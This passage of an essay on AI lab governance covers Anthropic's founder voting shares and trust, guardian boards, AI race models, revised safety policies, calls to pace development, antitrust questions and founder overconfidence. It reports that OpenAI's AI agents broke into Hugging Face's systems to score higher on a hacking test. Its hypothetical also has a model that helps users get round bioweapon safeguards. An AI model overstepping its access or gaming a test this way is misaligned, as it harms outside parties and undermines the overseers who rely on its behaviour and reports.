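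The founders decide by majority how to vote that share. If there is no majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, three founders might support a proposal while three oppose it and one abstains. If 60 per cent of the Class A votes are in favour, 60 per cent of the founders' share's votes also count in favour, so the public shareholders have in effect decided the matter.

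Class F lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders are in the founders' company. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders can control 50.1 per cent of the votes, so if four left, two of the other three would be enough. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that the founders can also choose to give up control once ten years have passed since the listing.

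The founders' extra votes are meant partly to protect them from outside shareholders' pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes before. The listing also took away a board seat that investors used to fill. Holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors buy, elected Razavi, but the founders' majority now decides all three seats outside the trust's control. An older version of Anthropic's charter gave the investors' director a special role in approving certain matters, which the company listed in a secret agreement.

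Extra votes for founders are too common for concern about AI to be the whole reason for them. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. These figures don't show whether the founders make safer decisions than the investors they have shut out.

### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

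A rule about one of the trust's four board seats shows how the joint override that Mowshowitz found in the filing could work. If the trust nominates someone for this "designated" seat, or tries to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse, and the company's employees then vote on the matter. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on that committee, according to a Reuters article that KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?*, so she helps decide whether a dispute reaches the employees.

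A single seat can change who controls the board. The founders have enough votes to choose three of the seven directors. If the designated director sided with those three against the trust, they would have a majority of four. The trust would need the agreement of the committee or the employees to replace that director without cause. It could still replace its other three directors, but they would remain a minority.

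Under this rule, employees can only reject the trust's choice of director. They can't impose a director of their own or order a release. But a trust that expects to lose such a vote has a reason to choose someone both the founders and the staff like, which would make it harder to appoint a director known for stopping things.

Employees might also use the vote to protect safety, for instance by defending a careful director against the trust. But they could not start the process themselves, because they get a vote only if the committee first refuses the trust's decision.

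When the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, so that shareholders can't replace everyone at once. The trust will continue until it decides to withdraw, with the board's approval, or until holders of 85 per cent of the ordinary shares vote to end it. Holders of just over 15 per cent could block that vote. Investors could therefore remove Anthropic's trust only in unusual circumstances, and probably not for many years.

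Anthropic was due to issue the founders' share just before its public offering closed on 20 November 2026. None of these arrangements has had time to be tested by a serious disagreement.

### When guardians make things worse

People usually worry that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, agree that this can happen. They warn that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can hold them to account and they gain nothing personally from good decisions. Such guardians could lose investors a lot of money and also damage the mission.

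Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered sales there inconsistent with the mission.

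Customers boycotted Unilever in response, several US states sold their investments in it, and the two sides went to court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. In 2022 it gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025.

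Fried and Reiter see the same pattern of harm to both investors and the mission at OpenAI in 2023. They count Sutskever and Murati among the safety-minded researchers who later left to start competitors. They conclude that guardians "can be worse than useless".

Two failures are weak support for a general rule, and OpenAI's is a disputed example because WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal wasn't about safety. The guardians may also not have had too much power in either case. Unilever could ultimately overrule the Ben & Jerry's directors, and Microsoft and OpenAI's employees could leave the nonprofit with an empty company. Both boards could start a fight but lacked the power to win it, which fits Weiss's account of informal control.

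Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because it came with what they call a kill switch, the power of a large majority of stockholders to end the trust and remove its directors. They expect the switch to discourage trustees from making reckless decisions, and if it doesn't, investors can remove the trustees. They wrote about the rules before the October filing. The new rules appear to prevent investors from using the switch until the founders' control has ended, and to give founders and employees a more limited check on the trust until then.

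The drawback of a kill switch for safety is that investors would be most likely to use it when a guardian blocked something very profitable, which is when the public most needs a guardian who can't be dismissed. Fried and Reiter care about investors' losses as well as the mission, so they can reasonably accept this drawback, but someone who thinks a release could cause a pandemic would give it more weight.

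The lawyers who designed the trust also wanted some protection for investors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they described a rule that let a supermajority of stockholders check the trustees. The required share would rise over time because they thought the company would need to bind itself more firmly as its technology became more powerful. They called the arrangement a "modest experiment", which fits an untested rule at a start-up but is less reassuring at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

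### A guardian that has never been seen to block anything

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or end the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the same critic examined an earlier charter and concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the trust agreement, which was also unpublished. In early October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to release the agreement.

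The absence of a public veto is weak evidence that the trust has no power. Managers may not propose something they expect to be refused, and a director who persuades them to delay a plan has no reason to publicise it. The trust also had a full majority for only about a month in 2026. But a powerless trust would look the same from outside. Publishing the agreement would show what the trustees are allowed to do, but only a real disagreement, in which the company lost money because its directors insisted, would show that they are willing to use that power.

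Similarly, we can't tell from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra whether OpenAI's safety committee could have stopped a model that Altman wanted to release.

Weiss raises a different objection, that such boards and trusts could do harm by driving away the money and staff a responsible lab needs. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's investors made their funding conditional on removing the profit cap, whereas Anthropic sold a record amount of stock with its trust in place. Investors may object more to limits on their returns than to limits on their votes. They may also have bought Anthropic's shares because they expected the trust never to block anything important.

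### If a profitable model seemed unsafe

Suppose a lab has a new model that would bring in $2 billion a month. A few days before its release, tests suggest that it sometimes helps users get around safeguards against making biological weapons. The staff disagree about whether the result is real, and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

At OpenAI, the safety committee could order a halt that day without showing that the model had crossed a threshold, and investors would have no vote. Altman could try to persuade the committee's members, and those who also sat on the company's board would know how much money was at stake. If he ignored the order, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss him. Everyone involved would remember that when the board dismissed him in November 2023, he was reinstated within a week.

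Anthropic's trustees could not give such an order. Two trust-appointed directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee and could warn of a danger. But the filing doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that would send the decision to the board. If the directors did take it up, the trust's appointees would need four votes on a full board, and they could count on four only if whoever filled the empty seat agreed with them. The trustees could threaten to replace directors who gave way, though replacing them would probably take longer than a few days.

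In both companies, the overseers would learn about the danger mainly from the people whose decision they were checking. OpenAI has said its leaders brief the safety committee on tests before major releases. An overseer who hears that a result was probably chance can't easily tell whether this is honest scientific judgement or wishful thinking. This can go badly wrong even when directors have full legal authority. Toner complained that Altman gave OpenAI's old board inaccurate information about safety processes.

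Weiss thinks guardians may be worse than insiders at spotting danger, even though they have less reason to ignore it. A founder who understands how a model works may see a flaw that an independent director would miss. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that directors who are independent of investors don't necessarily care about the public. He also argued that a good board needs people close enough to the technology to understand it but distant enough to question it.

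OpenAI's committee looks better on this test than Anthropic's trust. Kolter and Christiano can read a technical report and ask for a further experiment. Anthropic's four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have experience of disasters, public policy and scientific evidence, but none is known mainly for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

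The trustees may not need that expertise themselves if they choose directors who have it. Narasimhan runs a company that has to prove to regulators that each new drug is safe enough to sell. He would recognise the problem when a worrying result comes from too small a trial, and could insist that Anthropic repeat the test before the launch. But the people running the model's tests would still work for Amodei, and the directors would have to trust them or pay outsiders to check their work.

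## Competition between labs as a separate cause

A director who can stop a release still has to think about what other labs will do in the meantime. An investor who wants returns would hurry a lab even if it had no competitors, because money is worth more the sooner it arrives. Competitors add a separate pressure because one of them may release a model first. Google pays for DeepMind out of its own revenue, but DeepMind would still lose customers and researchers if OpenAI or Anthropic built much better models.

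Venture-capital funding and competition between labs both lead to earlier releases, so it is hard to tell their effects apart by observing a lab. Mathematical models of a race can help because they let us vary one pressure while holding the other fixed.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

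A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose μ and e are both 1, and two teams compete without knowing their own or each other's capability. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning and so a 40 per cent chance of building a successful AI. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its chance of building a successful AI rises to nearly 42 per cent. The other team then has the same reason to cut its own safety level.

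Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.5. A team that cut further, to 0.4, would have slightly less than a 24 per cent chance of success, compared with 25 per cent if it stayed at 0.5. Neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. With n teams, the equilibrium is at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent. If the teams had been able to agree on complete safety, each would have had a 50 per cent chance of success, twice what it has now, with no chance of disaster. Neither team in this example has an investor or misjudges the danger, but the race still makes both worse off by their own standards.

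### More teams and more information

The equations in the model give these chances of disaster for some other cases.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Two teams, enmity of 0.5 | Two teams, μ of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. Raising μ makes it less likely, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners. But when μ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

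More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without risking defeat is equal to its lead in capability. If the teams' capabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, that level is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At any higher level, the other team could win by dropping most of its precautions. With a lead of only 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent.

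### What money adds to the race

Venture funding can make the race between labs more dangerous by adding competitors and narrowing the gaps between them. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines could not have competed without venture money, and a lab that is behind can use it to buy more chips and hire the leader's researchers.

A bigger prize raises the chance of disaster by increasing enmity. Suppose two teams each care equally about avoiding a disaster and about the profits from winning. Their enmity is then 0.5, and they take full precautions if they know neither their own capability nor each other's. If the profits become three times as important to them, their enmity rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a policy that makes the prize smaller, in which labs promise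 in advance to share exceptionally large profits.

Investment can also make the race between labs safer. If most of it goes to one lab, that lab's lead grows and it can be more cautious without falling behind. An investor with shares in two labs also cares less which of them wins. Amazon and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they should care less than a founder whose whole fortune is in one company.

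Competition and funding are only partly separate causes. Labs would race without outside investors, but investors help determine how many labs take part, how close the race is and how much the winner gets.

### What the model leaves out

In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, the race happens once and has one winner. Real labs release a new AI system every few months, and several earn money at the same time. Safety only slows a team down in the model, whereas a real lab can win customers with a more reliable product. The model also leaves out bargaining between teams and government rules.

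*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race that takes many rounds. Careless teams move faster and save money, but each time they skip a precaution they become more likely to suffer a setback that hurts only them, so even a selfish team has some reason to be careful. The assumption that setbacks hurt only the careless team fits a lab whose faulty product drives away its customers, but not one whose AI helps a stranger make a weapon, because that harms other people.

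*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a race against an opponent. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on the opponent's earlier actions. Their attitudes to risk could not fully explain this behaviour. A game is only weak evidence about a company with lawyers and a board, but it suggests that people will compromise on safety to catch up without an investor telling them to.

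*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between labs over time. It covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that is better than human scientists in every field. Labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable, and going slower gives safety research more time. In the model, with three competing labs, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint profit, the period would last 69 months and have a 6 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

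Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, so they are assumptions, not findings. The more useful results show what happens when one thing changes. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four. If the prize for winning falls from half the industry's value to a quarter, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 49 per cent. This supports the idea that funding is dangerous when it adds labs or makes winning more valuable.

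### Impatient owners and anxious competitors

Gan's equations also allow a rough comparison between investors' impatience and competition. A racing lab in the model will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the accumulated danger by about 8.3 points. (A point is close to a percentage point of risk when the risk is small.) Of these, 7.5 points come from the lab's fear of losing the prize, 0.5 from its counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.25 from impatience for profits.

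Investors look almost irrelevant here because Gan assumes that the labs' owners would be content with a return of 3 per cent a year. Venture investors want far more. At 20 per cent a year, impatience and ignored danger would together explain about 5 of the 8.3 points, leaving 3.3 to be explained by competition for the prize.

An owner that impatient would also hurry a lab with no competitors. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe for such a lab would be between 12 and 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under a patient owner. Competition still does more harm than impatience in this comparison. How much more depends on the return the people in charge want, which may differ from the return their investors want.

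### Promises that depend on competitors

If competition affects safety decisions, labs should be reluctant to promise precautions that their competitors might not take. Several have said so in their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

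Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is good evidence for competition as a separate cause, because DeepMind had no venture investors.

Anthropic originally made a firmer promise, one that did not depend on what anyone else did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that these levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as PC Gamer quotes.

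Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its new promises depend on the state of competition between labs.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
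|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection, and delay if necessary |
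| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the case that worries people most. The first commitment also closely resembles the race with public information, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but it is no longer required to.

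### Why Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful lab stopped alone, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

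The company gave other reasons in its announcement of the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that it had more powerful models before the results came in. Governments had been slow to act. And one company might not be able to provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable intelligence agencies.

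These problems would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors, and under the old promise they would have been reasons to stop. Anthropic treated them as reasons to change the promise only because it believed that stopping alone would do no good, so its case depends mostly on the argument about competition. Anthropic also acknowledged that no developer had yet paused while others carried on with weak protections, but it thought this was likely to happen and was preparing for it.

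Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

A safeguard is of little use if a lab can drop it as soon as keeping it might hurt its business. But Anthropic said it had rejected the option of keeping the old wording and quietly defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It also agreed to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviews in some cases. The public may therefore learn more about the danger but have less assurance that Anthropic will stop.

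None of the published reasons mentions investors. This is weak evidence that investors played no part, because a company would have little to gain by naming them.

### Calls for a slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, because it worried that AI systems might soon design their own successors. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, compared the situation to driving a car with only a gas pedal (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Lawfare). It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

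In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a hacking test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that labs might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of several labs signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. According to The AI Daily Brief, they argued that competitive pressure prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

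Some labs temporarily slowed parts of their work. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing," not just ad hoc decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the day after the article appeared.

Dario Amodei published his own proposal on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

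1. Each lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let outsiders verify a slowdown but would not itself cause one. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal the same day.

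On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Anthropic filed to list its shares in October.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still thought a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

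### Whether labs may agree to go slower

An agreement between labs would solve the problem in the race model, but it might be illegal. Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer their customers, and a promise by the leading labs to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for one.

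On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through public statements on 12 September, and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They don't object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

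The lawsuit gives labs a real reason to be careful about what they say to each other. But it rests on four executives supporting an idea in public, and a court may well decide that this was not an agreement.

Lawyers also disagree about whether labs need special permission to cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators. Sharing a method for testing models is much easier to defend legally than agreeing on a release date, so antitrust law is a better excuse for avoiding a coordinated slowdown than for avoiding any cooperation on safety.

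Others suspect the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

### A real problem or a convenient excuse

Those who believe the labs can point out that the race model predicts the labs' behaviour. In the two-team example, each team wants everyone to be safe and still cuts its own precautions. A lab in that position would ask for a common rule and keep releasing models until it got one. Without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who may find things that embarrass it.

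A sceptic could say that the labs get credit for caution while giving up very little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit on every lab's pace could preserve the leader's advantage, and a lab that refuses to slow down alone can keep selling until such a limit exists. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but doubts that the companies should regulate themselves.

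The claim that slowing alone achieves nothing is also too strong, at least in Gan's model. If one of three labs slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the others slow somewhat too, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But Gan's labs are equally careful, so the model can't be used to test Anthropic's worry that less responsible labs would take the lead. It also leaves out the money a lab would lose in the years before the race ends, and Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for.

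Both readings could be correct, since Amodei may sincerely fear a race and also benefit from the solution he prefers. The best evidence would come from a time when Anthropic had a clear lead. Its policy would then require it to delay a dangerous model, and it could no longer say that a competitor was about to release the same thing. If it released the model without delay, competition would look like an excuse. The nearest example so far is its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview for about two months, but the restriction may also have been good for business.

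We could also learn a lot from how labs respond to a law that threatens their revenue. A lab that sincerely wants a common rule should support penalties and outside inspections, even if the rule lets smaller competitors catch up. One that wants to protect its position would prefer a rule that is expensive for newcomers and easy for itself.

If the subscribers' lawsuit goes ahead, the court may order the companies to hand over internal messages and forecasts. These could show whether executives expected a slowdown to cost them money or to protect their lead. They might also show whether managers discussing a delay worried about a competitor's next model or about investors' reactions.

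## Overconfidence, and whether funding selects for it

Competition can push a lab's leaders to take risks they understand, whereas overconfident leaders underestimate the risks they take. Critics blame venture funding for putting overconfident people in charge. To assess that claim, we need to know whether founders are overconfident and whether investors favour them for it.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

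Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* separates three errors that psychologists and economists have called overconfidence. Overestimation means rating one's own ability, performance or chance of success too highly, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement means ranking oneself too highly among other people, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers often test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, by giving a range they are 90 per cent sure contains it. People's ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

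A person can make one of these errors without the others. Suppose everyone expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores two. A student who is unsure how she did might guess that she got three. She knows even less about her classmates, so her guess for them stays closer to five, perhaps four. She has overestimated her score but still believes she did worse than the others. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their own performance but think they did better than everyone else. Moore and Healy found that overprecision was more persistent than the other two errors.

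If making advanced AI safe is hard, their theory predicts that labs will overrate their own safety work without thinking it better than their competitors'.

From the outside, optimism, a taste for risk and lying can all look like overconfidence. An optimist expects things to go well in general, and may be right. Someone with a taste for risk can know the odds exactly and still take a gamble others would refuse. A liar doesn't believe the reassuring things they say.

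| Explanation | Example of a lab's decision |
|---|---|
| Overestimation | It launches a model because it expects its filter to block 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The filter blocks 90 per cent. |
| Overplacement | It launches because it believes its safeguards are the best in the industry. They are about average. |
| Overprecision | It cancels further tests because it is sure the chance of a serious accident is between 1 and 2 per cent. Its data fit anything from 0 to 10 per cent. |
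| Optimism | It puts off work on a safety problem because it expects researchers somewhere to solve it within a year. |
| Taste for risk | It correctly puts the chance of a serious accident at 5 per cent and decides that the profits are worth it. |
| Lying | Its leaders believe the chance is 5 per cent and tell the public it is negligible. |

Better evidence could change an overconfident lab's decision. It would do nothing to a lab that already knew the odds and liked them.

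Founders don't seem to have an unusual taste for risk. In *Missing the boat* (2017), a sample of highly successful entrepreneurs chose between possible ventures, and 83 per cent picked one of the two least likely to lose money. Their choices also depended on whether they would be using their own money or investors'. Most other studies have found that entrepreneurs are about as willing to take risks as anyone else. But Hogarth and Karelaia warn in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* that such studies leave out founders who have failed and left the market.

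### Are founders overconfident?

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly of shops and service firms. The researchers asked the owners for the odds that their business would succeed. A third gave ten chances in ten, and 81 per cent gave seven or better. On average, the owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in ten and "any business like yours" 5.9. Only 5 per cent thought their own prospects were worse than those of similar businesses.

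Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 per cent of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, but an owner who sells or closes a business hasn't necessarily failed. Hogarth and Karelaia cite later research in which about half of firms closed within four years, and owners considered about two thirds of those closures unsuccessful. That implies a failure rate of about a third. By this standard, the owners in the survey were still too hopeful, but much less so.

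More worryingly, well-prepared and badly prepared owners were about equally hopeful. Education, experience, starting capital and similar factors together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the odds they gave. However, they had already committed their savings and, typically, 60 hours a week. People tend to talk up a choice once they have made it, so the owners may have been less sure before they started.

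In 1997, Lowell Busenitz and Jay Barney compared 124 founders with 95 managers from large companies. They showed each person a series of paired causes of death and asked which of the two was more common and how sure the person was of each answer. The founders' confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than the managers' did. *Looking Upstream and Downstream in Entrepreneurial Cognition* (Canavati, 2016) repeated the comparison with a wider and more recent survey. FORRT's replication database lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations*.

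The finding therefore seems fairly solid, but it is unclear which of two errors it measures. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of their answers and gets 70 per cent right has both overrated their performance and been too sure of what they know. Moore and Healy point out that questions with two answers can't separate these errors.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested overplacement with real money in 1999. In each round, a group of 12 to 16 people decided at the same time whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and each entrant beyond the market's capacity lost $10. Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, and performance on a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz, determined it in others. Participants took the test after making all their entry decisions.

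More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Most of them had predicted the number of entrants accurately, so they seem to have expected to beat the others even in a crowded market. The effect was larger when people had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their pay. They apparently forgot that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason. Researchers at an AI lab could easily make this mistake, since their competitors also hire people who have been the best at almost everything they have tried.

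Hogarth and Karelaia dispute this reading of the experiment. People who know they are good at trivia have more reason to enter when trivia, rather than chance, decides the ranking. In a small market where failure is expensive, even imperfect knowledge of one's own skill should bring in more entrants, so the difference between the two kinds of round doesn't prove overconfidence. This explains the basic result better than it explains the behaviour of the volunteers, who should have expected stronger opponents.

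A later experiment by Moore and two colleagues also limits the finding. Collins reports in *Overconfidence* that too many people entered markets where competing looked easy, and too few entered markets where it looked difficult. Competing with OpenAI looks difficult, so on this evidence we might expect too few people to found AI labs. Those who found one anyway must have some other reason, good or bad, to think they will succeed.

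Forecasts that researchers can check against results are better evidence of overconfidence than opinions about success. *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* (Yang, Gaulin and Seegert, 2022) followed about 1,000 small firms in Utah for 13 months. In a preliminary analysis, owners overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5 per cent, which would compound to 80 per cent over a year. The ranges they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result were 21 percentage points too narrow. Owners of firms at least seven years old did about as badly on both measures.

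Yang and colleagues cite one survey in which large firms did not overestimate their growth on average. But in another survey they cite, the finance chiefs of major corporations gave ranges that were too narrow by 27.7 points, a somewhat larger error than the Utah owners made. If AI labs resemble other large companies, their leaders may get better at predicting revenue as their companies grow but remain much too sure of their predictions.

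### How an unbiased group can produce an overconfident winner

Investors can end up with overconfident founders even if founders as a group are not overconfident. Suppose a hundred founders each have a 10 per cent chance of success. Their estimates of that chance have independent errors and are as likely to be too low as too high. The errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 0 and 20 per cent.

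The most confident founder will still put the chance at about 35 per cent, because the largest of a hundred such errors is typically two and a half standard deviations. An investor who backs that founder has chosen someone whose estimate is more than three times the true chance, even though nobody in the group tends to exaggerate. The ten most confident founders would say about 27 per cent on average. In a group of a thousand, the most confident founder would say about 42 per cent.

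In this example every founder has the same chance of success, so differences in their confidence are noise. We can also let their true chances vary around an average of 10 per cent, so that a confident founder is more likely to be a good one.

| Standard deviation of true chances | Standard deviation of errors | What the most confident of 100 founders says | That founder's true chance | Overestimate |
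|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 points | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| 5 points | 10 points | 38% | 16% | 22 points |
| 5 points | 2.5 points | 24% | 21% | 3 points |

In the middle row, confidence is a useful signal but badly exaggerated. A sensible investor would pick the founder who claims a 38 per cent chance, because the actual chance of 16 per cent is still much better than the average of 10. The investor can privately discount the claim, so the exaggeration does them no harm. But the founder now runs a company and still believes the 38 per cent. Investors can therefore put overconfident people in charge without being fooled themselves.

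The bottom row supports a common defence of confident founders, that they know something others don't. When people can judge their own prospects accurately, the most confident founder is the best one and is nearly right about their chances. The argument that funding selects for overconfidence is therefore strongest where nobody has much experience to judge by.

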